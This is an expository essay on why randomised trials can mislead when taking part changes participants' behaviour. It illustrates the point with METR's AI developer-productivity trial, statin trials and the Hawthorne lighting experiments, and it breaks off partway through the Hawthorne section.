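# External validity of randomised trials when enrolment changes participant behaviour

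## What a randomised trial measures and what enrolment adds

A randomised controlled trial assigns people by chance either to get a treatment or to go without it, so that comparing the two groups, or "arms", shows what the treatment does. The method comes from medicine, was adopted by economists and other social scientists, and is now also used to measure how much AI systems help people with their work. The classic doubt about such trials is whether they have external validity, meaning that an effect found inside the trial also holds outside it. Most discussion of this doubt is about other people and places, but a trial's result can also be wrong for its own participants outside the trial, because during it they knew they were taking part and were paid, watched and given rules.

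Suppose a programmer helps maintain a large open-source project, and a research group offers her $150 an hour to continue her usual work under a few conditions. She lists the jobs she intends to do, and a computer randomly decides, for each one, whether she may use AI tools. She records her screen and notes how long each job takes. The researchers compare the times and find that she was slower when she could use AI. Should she give up AI next month, when she is no longer being paid by the researchers, recording her screen or having her access to AI decided at random?

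METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind with 16 developers in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Newer tools have since replaced the ones those developers used, so the figure is now only of historical interest. The programmer's question remains open, and a larger sample or better randomisation would not answer it.

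### Potential outcomes and the average treatment effect

Any one job would take a participant a certain time with AI and a certain time without it. She will do the job only once, so nobody will see both times. Statisticians call the two times potential outcomes and define the effect of the treatment on that job as the difference between them.

Because the question here is about life inside and outside a trial, the notation needs two slots. Write Y(s,a) for the outcome when trial participation is s (1 in the trial, 0 outside) and treatment is a (1 treated, 0 not). The effect of AI on one of her jobs in the trial is then Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). What she wants to know about next month is Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), and the trial supplies no data at all with s = 0. (The unit is usually a person. In her trial it is a job, and the reasoning is the same.)

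The average treatment effect is the mean of such differences over a stated group under stated conditions. Suppose she brings four jobs to the trial and we can see both potential outcomes for each, which never happens in practice.

| Job | Hours without AI, Y(1,0) | Hours with AI, Y(1,1) | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| D | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | −1 |

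A random draw assigns two of the four jobs to the AI arm, and the six possible draws are equally likely. Depending on the draw, the mean of the AI arm minus the mean of the other arm is −4.5, −2.5, −2, 0, +0.5 or +2.5 hours. These differences average −1 hour, which is the average treatment effect. "Unbiased" means only that the estimate is right on average over the draws that could have happened.

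Every job has the same chance of being assigned to the AI arm, so the mean of that arm, averaged over all possible draws, equals the mean of Y(1,1) for the whole set. Likewise, the mean of the other arm averages out to the mean of Y(1,0). The difference between the two is the average treatment effect, because a difference of means equals the mean of the differences. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call this result remarkable because it requires so few assumptions. They also point out that the last step works only for means. A trial does not reveal the median effect, or how widely effects vary, unless the researcher assumes a good deal more, so the programmer would not learn from her four jobs that AI hurt on C and helped enormously on D.

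An unbiased estimate can also be far from the true average effect in a single trial. One draw in six gives an estimate of +2.5 hours, which would mean that AI slows her down, when on average it saves her an hour. Deaton and Cartwright split any such estimate into the average effect on the units that got the treatment and the net imbalance between the arms in everything else that affects the outcome. In the unlucky draw, the AI arm contains C and D. AI saves an average of 1.5 hours on those two jobs, but they are also the longest, and without AI they take four hours longer on average than A and B. Adding −1.5 and 4 gives the estimate of +2.5. Randomisation makes the imbalance zero on average over hypothetical repetitions of the trial. It can still be large in any one trial, though it tends to shrink as the sample grows. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, a paper on trial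 design in psychiatry, gives the same warning about small medical trials.

### Three assumptions

Randomisation deals with differences between the arms that exist at assignment. Deaton and Cartwright add that the arms must not come to differ afterwards in anything other than the treatment that affects the outcome. Textbooks usually state these conditions as three assumptions.

The treatment must be well defined, so that "AI allowed" means the same thing for everyone who gets it. With a pill, quality control mostly ensures this, but AI products change while people are using them, often without notice. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI assistance. One described a model that began to refuse requests it had earlier accepted, although its name stayed the same. If such a change reaches all participants alike, the comparison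 between arms can still be valid, but it then estimates the effect of access to a changing product over some months.

There must also be no interference, meaning that one unit's outcome must not depend on another unit's assignment. A student without AI may pick up a method that a classmate got from a chatbot, for example. When the units are jobs done by one person, what she learns on one job can affect her work on another. One developer in METR's trial remarked that the AI tool had found a helper function in their own project that they had not known about. The developer would still know about that function on later jobs where AI was forbidden.

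Finally, the exclusion restriction requires that assignment affect the outcome only through the treatment. *The ethics of clinical trials* says the treatment should be the sole difference between the groups, which is an idealisation in actual trials. Drug trials get closer to it by using a placebo, a dummy pill that keeps patients from knowing which group they are in. But a programmer always knows whether she is allowed to use AI. If she works harder on the jobs where AI is forbidden to prove a point, assignment has affected her time through something other than AI use.

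Being assigned a treatment also differs from using it. In METR's trial, developers with permission to use AI could use any tool they liked or none. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled by hand, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the jobs that allowed it, and the researchers found three cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. Becker and colleagues compared jobs by whether they had been randomly assigned to allow AI, regardless of whether the developer used it. This comparison estimates the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of assignment to a treatment whether or not the person uses it. Sorting jobs by actual use instead would bring the developers' own choices back into the comparison, and they presumably use AI more on some sorts of job than others.

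Contamination is the use of the treatment by people assigned to go without it. It normally shrinks the intention-to-treat effect towards zero, because it makes the two arms more alike. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected much more contamination in AI trials than in drug trials, because patients in the control arm usually cannot get the drug.

### Internal and external validity

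A study has internal validity if it correctly identifies the causal effect for its own participants under its own conditions. It has external validity if that effect also holds for other people, tasks or conditions. The usual concerns about external validity are that students stand in for professionals or that short artificial tasks stand in for real work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes common standards for such trials, advises readers to treat a single study as information about one specific configuration of people, task and system.

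Enrolment fits awkwardly into this scheme. Next month the programmer will have the same skills and be working on the same project, and she may have the same AI tool. Every item on the usual checklist will match, and only her enrolment status, s, will have changed from 1 to 0.

Deaton and Cartwright object to the demand for external validity. They argue that expecting the same average effect in a new setting asks too much of a trial and also undervalues it, because its results can be useful in combination with other knowledge even where the effect differs. That seems right. To apply a trial's estimate to ordinary work, one therefore has to know how taking part affected people, and the estimate does not contain that information.

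### What enrolment adds

Before doing any work, the programmer learns roughly what the study is about and consents to take part. She therefore knows that the researchers are interested in AI and speed. Anyone put off by the terms is already missing from the data.

Enrolment also adds observation. Developers in METR's trial typically recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled the developers' activity in 143 hours of recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. Ruby, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, recalled being more conscientious than usual during the trial. In ordinary work, Ruby would start a prompt, look at Facebook or X while it ran, and keep looking long after it had finished.

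The effect of pay is harder to judge. In the discussion under that post, a reader objected that an hourly rate rewards slow work. The researchers had considered a bonus for each finished job but rejected it, since developers might split jobs into smaller pieces or lower their standards to finish sooner. They expected hourly pay to have little effect beyond getting people to join. Ruby agreed that this was true in at least one case, because the money went to Ruby's employer and there was too much to do to drag the work out.

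METR also gave developers subscriptions to Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and live training in how to use it. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, so the trial changed some participants' tools and skills as well as whether they were allowed to use AI. Developers had to forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before it was randomly assigned to an arm. They also had to split jobs of more than two hours where they could, and one developer said afterwards that the work was ordinary but "sampled from the small end". After assignment, they knew which arm each job was in.

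Developers generally told Becker and colleagues that the differences from their normal routine had not affected them much. Their reports are some evidence, but limited, because the same developers estimated after the trial that AI had cut their times by 20%, when the trial measured an increase. They may also have misjudged how the screen recorder affected their speed.

### Three kinds of consequence

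Why these additions matter depends on where they act. In a hypothetical trial of a meal-planning app, half the households get the app for a month, half do without, and all photograph their grocery receipts so that researchers can see what they spend.

Enrolment changes some behaviour in both arms. A family that knows a stranger will read its receipts buys fewer sweets, with or without the app. The comparison is still fair because both groups have changed, but it now covers only unusually careful shoppers, and the app may do more or less for careless ones. The same measure can also affect the two arms unequally. All of Ruby's jobs were screen-recorded, but the lapses this may have prevented happened during waits for the AI to respond to a prompt, so recording may have changed the jobs done with AI more than the others.

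Other changes differ by arm. Families not given the app may feel unfairly treated and start writing careful lists on paper. Families given the app may consult it for every meal because they think the researchers want them to. Several developers in METR's trial reported something like the latter, saying that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI unproductively. Whether this counts as an error depends on the research question. Someone who wants to isolate what the software can do would exclude behaviour caused by participants' beliefs about it. Someone interested in realistic use might include that behaviour, since people have beliefs about AI outside trials as well. Paskov and colleagues treat this as the central choice in interpreting such results. Even when the aim is to study realistic use, the beliefs that a trial prompts may differ from those people have in everyday life.

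Enrolment can also change who or what enters a trial. A family that depends on a meal-planning app may not join a study that could take it away for a month, and a family that does join may delay starting until after a birthday party. Random assignment is still fair among the households and weeks that remain, but they no longer represent households and weeks in general. In a later METR trial, some developers declined to take part and others held back tasks they did not want to do without AI (METR, 2026).

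### Human uplift studies

Trials like the programmer's are what people in AI policy call human uplift studies. These studies, usually randomised trials, measure how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. The name is a little unfortunate because "uplift" implies improvement, and METR's developers got slower.

Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from AI access, with Britain's AI Safety Institute, which reserves the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. Among AI companies, Anthropic uses it mostly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next, which involves no human participants. Readers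 of a company's safety report should check which meaning its "uplift" figure uses.

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees show how much such studies vary in subject and size. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and others with software, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences. Seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The people running three of the studies did not expect to publish them, for proprietary or security reasons.

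AI developers use the results to decide whether a model has reached a level of danger defined in advance in their own safety frameworks, and what safeguards it then needs. The European Union's AI Act also mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws do not specifically require randomised trials, but trials are among the few methods that measure what a system does for the person using it, while most tests only compare systems with each other.

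The gap between the trial and ordinary life is wider for these users than for the programmer. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit attackers, so they recruit students or professionals, who have signed a consent form and have quite different reasons for making an effort. The decision a trial is meant to inform is also rarely about the conditions of the study. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well users can do a task with AI now, which a trial can address, with how well they would do it a few years after the model's release, once they have had time to get good at it.

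## Which guarantees hold when taking part changes outcomes

The programmer's trial estimates how AI changes the time her jobs take while she is enrolled, but she wants to know how it will change that time next month. Companies and regulators usually have a harder question, because their decisions also concern people who never joined the trial. A little algebra shows how much the answers can differ and when they agree.

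### Two effects and the gap between them

E denotes an average, and capital S is 1 if a person actually took part in the trial and 0 if not. The lowercase s in Y(s,a) is a hypothetical participation status that we can imagine for anyone, including people who did not take part.

Randomisation makes treatment independent of the potential outcomes, which is how *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) expresses the point of an experimental design. The lottery includes only people in the trial, so this independence covers Y(1,1) and Y(1,0) and nothing else. The difference between the arms is therefore an unbiased estimate of

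E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | S = 1],

which is the average effect of treatment under trial conditions among people who took part. The usual question concerns

E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)],

the average effect under ordinary conditions in some target population, such as all the developers at a firm. Both the conditions and the people have changed. To separate the two changes, take the effect that the trial's own participants would see under ordinary conditions, E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | S = 1], and both subtract it from the gap and add it back. The gap is then the sum of two terms:

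Interaction: E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | S = 1] − E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | S = 1]

Selection: E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | S = 1] − E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

The interaction term, or participation-treatment interaction, is the difference between the treatment's effect inside the trial and its effect on the same people outside it. The selection term is the difference between the treatment's effect on participants and its average effect on the target population, both under ordinary conditions. If participants make up a share p of that population, the selection term equals (1 − p) times the difference between the effect on participants and the effect on everybody else. For a trial of 16 developers and a target population of all developers, p is practically zero, so the selection term is almost the full difference. For the programmer, the selection term is zero as long as next month's jobs resemble the ones she brought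 to the trial, and only the interaction term remains.

The interaction and selection terms can have opposite signs. Suppose AI saves participants 1.5 hours per task in the trial and would save them 2 hours outside it, while the average developer would save 1.5. The interaction is +0.5 hours and the selection term is −0.5, so the trial's estimate matches the average developer's saving only by coincidence, and it understates what the participants would save outside the trial.

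Drawing participants at random from the target population would make the selection term zero on average. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review for doctors, calls this virtually impossible in clinical trials, because patients arrive at the clinic over time and must meet the entry criteria. Even where researchers manage it, the participants are still enrolled in a trial, so the interaction remains.

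The decomposition also assumes that one person's outcome outside the trial does not depend on how many others get the treatment. Deaton and Cartwright give a counterexample. Fertiliser raises the income of the cocoa growers who get it in a trial, but if all growers use it, the extra cocoa lowers the price and growers as a whole can end up poorer. This reversal is unrelated to enrolment and would add another term to the gap.

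### What survives and what fails

If taking part changes outcomes, the trial still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect under trial conditions, and tests of whether there is any such effect remain valid. Suppose AI made no difference, so that each job in the trial would have taken the same time in either arm. A researcher could then calculate the difference between the arms for every possible random assignment and see how unusual the actual one was. The calculation uses only times recorded in the trial, so it does not matter whether enrolment made them shorter. Deaton and Cartwright regard this kind of error calculation as the real achievement of Ronald Fisher, the statistician who introduced randomisation.

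Testing whether the average effect is zero is a little harder, since AI could help on some jobs and hurt on others. Researchers mostly use a t-test, which is an approximation. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials in which most people gained nothing from the treatment and a few gained enormously, with a true population average of zero. A test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it 14% of the time with 25 people per arm and 6% with 500. Part of the excess arose because average effects in small samples differed from the population's, and part because a single outlier can distort the test. Many trials of AI assistance are small enough for this to matter, but the problem would exist even if enrolment had no effect.

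Results that depend on Y(0,1) or Y(0,0) are no longer guaranteed. The average time in the control arm may differ from the average time people take without AI in ordinary work. The trial's estimate of AI's effect on ordinary work can therefore have the wrong size or sign.

### An example in hours per task

Suppose that in ordinary work a task takes 10 hours without AI and 8 hours with it. The same people then join a trial large enough that chance does not affect the results, and enrolment changes their behaviour in one of three ways.

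| Situation | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Difference | Time with AI as a share of time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10 | 8 | −2 | 80% |
| Enrolment takes 1 hour off both arms | 9 | 7 | −2 | 78% |
| Enrolment takes 10% off both arms | 9 | 7.2 | −1.8 | 80% |
| Enrolment speeds up only the arm without AI | 7.5 | 8 | +0.5 | 107% |

Enrolment might take an hour off both arms if people skip a break they would otherwise take once per task. The difference between the arms would still be right, but the trial would show AI cutting the time by 22%, when outside the trial it cuts it by 20%, from 10 hours to 8. Steadier concentration might instead take 10% off both arms, which would leave the percentage right but the difference wrong by 0.2 hours. These errors are small because the changes are small. If enrolment took 5 hours off both arms, the trial would show AI cutting the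 time from 5 hours to 3, which is 40%.

It therefore matters whether a trial reports its effect in hours or as a percentage. METR's figure of 19% would have changed if taking part had cut the same number of minutes from every job, but not if it had changed the time for every job by the same proportion.

When only the controls speed up, for example because they want to prove that they can manage without AI, the trial finds that AI slows people down, even though it saves them two hours in their ordinary work. The randomisation has worked, and recruiting more participants would only make the estimate of +0.5 hours more precise. If the controls had sped up to exactly 8 hours, the same as the AI group, a valid test would correctly find no effect in the trial, but a manager would be wrong to conclude that AI does nothing for the team.

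If Y(1,0) means the time taken by someone who is in the trial and knows that AI is forbidden, including any effect of wounded pride, the trial's estimate of +0.5 hours is unbiased. If the estimate is meant to isolate the effect of the software, the exclusion restriction has failed. Either way, the estimate is off by 2.5 hours for ordinary work.

The trial can also overstate the time AI saves. If enrolment only stopped people from drifting off to social media while the AI responds, as it may have done for Ruby, the task might take 10 hours without AI and 7 with it. The trial would then show a saving of 3 hours, when the saving outside the trial is 2.

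### How large the interaction can be

Nobody observes the interaction directly, but rearranging it shows what it depends on. The four averages in it can be grouped by arm:

E[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | S = 1] − E[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | S = 1]

The interaction is the change that enrolment makes to the average time with AI, minus the change it makes to the average time without AI. If each change is at most d in size, the interaction is at most 2d in size. It reaches 2d only when enrolment changes the two averages by d in opposite directions. If both averages change in the same direction, the interaction is at most d, because the smaller change is subtracted from the larger.

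In the hours example, suppose d is 1 hour, so enrolment can change the time in each arm by up to an hour. It could cut the time without AI from 10 hours to 9 and raise the time with AI from 8 to 9, and the trial would then show no benefit even though AI saves two hours in ordinary work. More generally, the sign of the effect outside the trial is certain only if the effect inside it is larger than 2d. If the measured saving is 2 hours and d is half an hour, participants would save between 1 and 3 hours in ordinary work, before any allowance for chance. For anyone else, the selection term must be added too.

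A similar bound applies to percentage effects. Suppose enrolment can change the average time in each arm by up to 10%, and take METR's 19% slowdown at face value. If enrolment made the AI jobs 10% longer and the other jobs 10% shorter, the ratio of AI to non-AI times outside the trial would be 1.19 × 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.97, so AI would have saved those developers 3%. With the directions swapped, AI would have slowed them by 45%. There is no evidence that enrolment shifted the two arms equally in opposite directions, but several developers reported overusing AI, which would lengthen the AI jobs without affecting the others.

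The bound is only as reliable as the value used for d, and we cannot estimate d from a trial in which everybody is enrolled. Evidence on d has to come from studies that vary participation or observation itself.

### Scaling up the trial along with the treatment

Epidemiologists have written extensively about applying trial results to people outside the trial. They call this generalising when those people would have been eligible to join, and transporting when the population is broader. The standard method is to measure characteristics such as age or experience and reweight the trial's results to match the target population. Most of this work assumed, often implicitly, that taking part does not itself change outcomes.

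Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, asked what the method estimates when that assumption is false. Their example is a trial of two operations for obesity, gastric bypass and the adjustable gastric band, with weight and quality of life measured after five years. They separate the invitation to join from participation because each can affect outcomes separately. An invitation that warns of the dangers of obesity may lead people to exercise even if they decline to join. Those who do join must attend regular clinic visits, where doctors may recommend a different diet, and the extra attention may lead patients to report a better quality of life.

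The behaviour of people who declined a trial does not always match how people would behave if there were no trial, because learning about it may have changed what they do. For example, a developer who read about METR's study and declined to join may have started timing her own work.

Dahabreh and colleagues concluded that when taking part in a trial itself affects outcomes, the trial data cannot identify the effect of changing only the treatment in the target population. ("Identify" means that the data would determine the answer if the sample were unlimited.) The data can identify the effect that treatment would have if the whole population also went through the trial's procedures. This requires the measured characteristics to capture everything that influences both joining and the outcome, and people with every relevant combination of characteristics to have some chance of being invited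 and of joining.

For the operations, that effect may be worth knowing, because a health service could adopt the extra visits and dietary advice along with the surgery and would then get the combination the trial studied. But trials tend to recruit surgical teams from hospitals that do many such operations and have better results, so the surgery itself might change when the service extends it to everyone. Scaling up the programmers' trial in the same way would make little sense, because the policy would not only give AI to every developer but also record their screens, pay them $150 an hour and make them forecast how long each job will take.

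Sometimes enrolment does not change behaviour because participants do not know they are in a trial. Dahabreh and colleagues describe an experiment at a large firm where researchers used insurance records to find eligible employees and randomly varied the wording of posted reminders about flu vaccination. An ethics waiver removed the need for consent, the letters did not mention a study, and the researchers got the outcomes from routine data. In such a trial, Y(1,a) plausibly equals Y(0,a) for everyone, which would make the interaction zero. Researchers could hardly do the same in a trial where they have to tell programmers which jobs they may use AI on.

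### Assuming that participation and treatment do not interact

*Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2024) shows that one further assumption is enough to recover the treatment effect under ordinary conditions. The assumption, which the paper states in several versions, is that participation does not interact with treatment. Taking part can still have a large effect on the outcome that does not run through the assigned treatment, which the paper calls a trial engagement effect.

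Their notation is essentially the same as the one used here. They imagine setting both participation and treatment for every person, which they call a joint intervention, and compare the resulting outcomes. Setting participation to s = 1 gives the effect of treatment under trial procedures, and setting it to s = 0 gives the effect in what they call usual care. They need data on the characteristics X, the treatment and the outcome for trial participants, but only X for everyone else. For simplicity, they also assume that everyone uses the treatment they are assigned, which was not true in METR's trial.

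Data from outside the trial would not easily supply the missing information, because people who are not enrolled choose their own treatment, and unmeasured traits can affect both that choice and the outcome.

Ung and colleagues start from five conditions:

- Consistency: a person who was in situation (s,a) shows the outcome Y(s,a).
- Exchangeability over participation: among people with the same X, those who joined and those who did not would have the same distribution of outcomes if all of them were put in the trial and given the same treatment.
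- Exchangeability over treatment: within the trial, people with the same X do not differ systematically between the arms. Randomisation takes care of this.
- A chance of either treatment: every kind of participant could have landed in either arm. Randomisation takes care of this too.
- A chance of joining: every kind of person in the target population had some probability of taking part.

These conditions give the 2019 result. Among participants with a given X, randomisation ensures that the average outcome in the treated arm estimates E[Y(1,1) | X, S = 1]. By exchangeability over participation, people with the same X who stayed away would have had the same average outcome in the trial, so this quantity equals E[Y(1,1) | X]. The same steps for the control arm give E[Y(1,0) | X]. Averaging the difference over the target population's distribution of X gives E[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] for that population,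 which is still an effect under trial procedures.

Everything so far goes into one formula:

μ = E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | X, S = 1, A = 0] ]

where A is the assigned treatment. The inner averages compare the arms of the trial for each kind of person, and the outer average weights the comparisons by how common each kind is in the target population. Suppose AI saves experienced developers 1 hour per task in the trial and newcomers 3 hours. If 80% of participants are experienced, the trial's overall saving is 1.4 hours. If only 40% of the firm's developers are, μ is a saving of 2.2 hours.

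The no-interaction assumption turns μ into the answer to the usual question. In its strictest form it states that for every individual

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0),

so that nobody's benefit from treatment depends on being in the trial. Proposition 1 holds that under this condition and the five others, μ equals E[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] in the target population.

Proposition 2 gives the same μ under a weaker assumption, which has to hold only on average among people with the same X. Enrolment may make AI an hour more useful to one of these developers and an hour less useful to another, as long as such differences cancel.

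Proposition 3 keeps this averaged version and relaxes exchangeability over participation. Exchangeability required joiners and non-joiners to have the same outcomes in the trial, but volunteers may be faster workers. The proposition instead assumes only that the effect of treatment under trial procedures, given X, is the same in participants as in the target population. If volunteers would be an hour faster than other people both with and without AI, exchangeability fails but the weaker condition holds.

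One assumption in Proposition 3 removes the gap's selection term, measured here within groups of similar people and under trial conditions, and the other removes the remaining term, the interaction. Researchers can address selection by sampling participants at random or by measuring the characteristics that matter and reweighting, but neither step helps with the interaction.

The formula for μ is the same as in earlier work, but researchers can now justify it by assuming that enrolment affects both arms equally, rather than that it has no effect. This weaker assumption is much easier to believe when, for example, payment makes everybody a little more diligent. However, the trial's own data cannot test it, and the result covers only the difference between treatments. The average times can still be wrong, as in the example where enrolment takes an hour off both arms.

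### The statin example and the choice of scale

Ung and colleagues illustrate the argument with a trial comparing a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with a placebo. The outcome is the risk of a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event over five years, and the target population is people with no history of coronary heart disease. Blood-pressure care in the trial differs from ordinary practice. This is a trial engagement effect because blood pressure affects the risk whichever pill a patient takes. Under the 2019 result, the data would identify only the combined effect of the statin and the trial's blood-pressure care.

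The HOPE-3 trial provides some evidence on whether statins work differently in patients with better-controlled blood pressure. Investigators randomised over 12,000 people at intermediate risk twice, once to a statin or a placebo and once to a pair of blood-pressure drugs or a placebo, so that all four combinations occurred. They found no strong evidence of an interaction on the relative scale, meaning that the statin reduced risk by a similar proportion with or without the blood-pressure drugs.

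That gives the assumption only limited support. Ung and colleagues caution that such tests can be imprecise and that the result depends on the scale used to measure the effect. The formula for μ requires that the statin lower risk by the same number of percentage points in both settings, whereas HOPE-3 provides evidence about proportional reductions. Blood-pressure treatment is also only one of the ways a trial differs from ordinary care.

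The scale matters because the two versions of the assumption almost never hold together. Call the average outcomes outside the trial c₀ without treatment and t₀ with it, and those inside it c₁ and t₁. No interaction on the absolute scale means that t₁ − c₁ = t₀ − c₀. No interaction on the relative scale means that t₁/c₁ and t₀/c₀ are the same ratio, r. If both are true, then

c₁(r − 1) = c₀(r − 1).

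Either r = 1 and the treatment has no effect on the average outcome, or c₁ = c₀ and enrolment has no effect on the control average, and therefore none on the treated average. If treatment and enrolment both change the average outcome, at least one version of the assumption is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in ordinary practice 10 people in 100 have an event without the statin and 8 in 100 have one with it. Better blood-pressure care in the trial halves the risk without the statin to 5 in 100. If the statin reduces risk by the same proportion in both settings, the risk with it in the trial is 4 in 100, so the trial shows 1 event prevented per 100 people, whereas the statin would prevent 2 in ordinary practice. If the statin instead prevents the same number of events per 100 people in both settings, the risk with it in the trial is 3 in 100, so the trial shows a 40% reduction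 in risk, whereas the reduction in ordinary practice would be 20%.

Ung and colleagues extend their results to the relative scale, but this version requires outcomes for untreated people in the target population, which the absolute version did not. If AI cuts the time by 20%, for example, researchers can calculate the hours saved only if they also know how long the work takes without AI in ordinary conditions. They must use background knowledge to decide which scale to assume, if either. For programmers, the choice depends on whether enrolment removes a fixed pause from each task or makes people work faster throughout, and researchers cannot determine which by comparing average times.

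### How much to ask of a trial

Deaton and Cartwright object that people usually treat external validity as a yes-or-no question of whether a result holds elsewhere. In their view, an unchanged result elsewhere is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trial to be useful. Even if the same effect does not appear elsewhere, a single trial can refute a general theory, show that a treatment can work somewhere, or show a donor whether a project achieved its aims where it ran.

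Enrolment somewhat limits even these modest uses. A trial may show AI slowing developers down only because the control arm worked unusually hard, as in the table above. That result would not refute any claim of interest about the software, including the claim that AI always speeds developers up.

Their account of why effects differ between places fits enrolment well. A cause usually works only alongside other conditions, which they call support factors. A television left on can burn down a house, but only if there is something like faulty wiring or tinder nearby. In their model, a person's outcome is the treatment multiplied by an effect that depends on support factors, plus the contribution of all other causes. Two populations have the same average treatment effect if and only if the support factors have the same average net effect in both. Enrolment can enter either term. If it acts as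 one of the other causes, like the hour taken off both arms, it cancels when we compare the arms. If it acts as a support factor, it produces the interaction described earlier, because every participant has it and nobody in ordinary work does.

Repeating the trial is then a weak remedy, because ten trials with paid and monitored developers could agree closely and all share the same interaction. Deaton and Cartwright illustrate the problem with Bertrand Russell's chicken, which concludes from long experience that the farmer comes every morning to feed it, until he kills it at Christmas. Commenting on their paper, Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele suggested that a meta-analysis could give a range likely to contain the effect in a new setting, if that setting were drawn at random from the types already studied. In *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2018) replied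 by asking what those types were. The objection is decisive here because a meta-analysis of trials includes only trial settings, never ordinary work.

Other commentators were more favourable to randomised trials. Imbens (2018), in *Comments On*, his reply to the paper, called himself "more sanguine". He saw the spread of experiments as part of a "credibility revolution" in economics, which since the late 1980s had made researchers pay attention to how their data could support a causal claim. He feared that the criticism would undo some of this progress. Senn (2018), in *Being a statistician means never having to say you are certain*, liked the half of the paper on generalising results much more than the half on internal validity, which he thought repeated some invalid old criticisms of randomisation. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed the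 paper's stand on the status of trials but was puzzled by its presentation of the alternatives.

Deaton and Cartwright replied that they accept the standard definitions of validity Imbens had quoted, but reject the idea that external validity is a property of a study's design or its estimate. They wrote that whether a result applies elsewhere depends on "material facts about the world", which need support from outside the study. This argument is persuasive about differences between places but less so about enrolment, because researchers decide what enrolment involves. The design of the flu-reminder experiment made the interaction implausible, whereas hourly pay and screen recording make one more likely. How people behave when nobody is studying them is still a fact about the world, but researchers have a good deal of control over how far behaviour in a trial departs from it.

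The epidemiologist John Ioannidis defended medical trials on different grounds, claiming that their results do not disagree across settings when compared as relative effects. Deaton and Cartwright found this hard to believe and were certain that it does not hold in the social sciences. If he were right about medicine, that would favour the relative version of the no-interaction assumption in medical trials, and the absolute version would generally be wrong wherever trial care changes the underlying risk.

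Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal method for transporting results, which uses causal diagrams to show what must be the same in two populations. Deaton and Cartwright recommend it with caveats, including that leaving a difference out of the diagram amounts to assuming there is none. Dahabreh and colleagues add that the method marks differences between the trial and the target population but does not represent enrolment itself, so in that form it does not address trial engagement effects.

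Basu (2018), in *The trials of randomized control*, argued that the need for trials is beyond dispute but that judging their external validity takes intuition and is inherently subjective. Deaton and Cartwright disagreed. By that standard, they argued, the established results of natural science would also be subjective, yet a web of experiments, observations and theory supports them. Ung and colleagues later came close to Basu's view, describing assumptions about interactions as "largely subjective in nature". The two views are closer than they look, because nobody can determine the interaction from a trial's results and somebody has to judge it, but evidence like that from HOPE-3 can make one judgement better than another. For trials of AI assistance, the corresponding evidence would show how much people change their behaviour when they know they are being studied, and whether they change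 it equally with and without AI.

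## How people behave when they know they are being studied

When people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied or observed, researchers usually call it a Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago. If the change is the same in both arms of a trial, it cancels out when we compare them. Studies of these effects therefore need to measure both how much being studied changes behaviour and whether that change differs for people who get a treatment, but most measure only the first.

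### The lighting experiments at Hawthorne

In 1924 the National Research Council began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. Engineers varied the artificial light in three rooms where women assembled telephone switches and wound coils of wire, and recorded their output. According to the textbook story, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights again. Later experiments with rest breaks and working hours, which ran until 1932, seemed to confirm this, and many readers concluded that attention itself makes people work harder.

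Nobody had formally analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and most scholars believed the records no longer existed. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) analysed records they had found in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The engineers had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so each new light level began on a Monday. Output rose just as much from Saturday to Monday when the lighting had stayed the same as when it had changed, because Saturday output was always very low.

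Levitt and List called the famous patterns in the Hawthorne lighting experiments "entirely fictional". In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level and fell back when the experiments stopped for the summer, which looks like a Hawthorne effect. In the second round, the engineers varied the light in only one room, but output rose in the other two as well, and all three declined again the following summer. People apparently just worked more slowly in summer.

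They did find weaker traces. After adjusting for lighting and long-term trends, output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, which would be a shift in level. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month, so either the effect built up slowly or the room where experiments continued was improving for other reasons.

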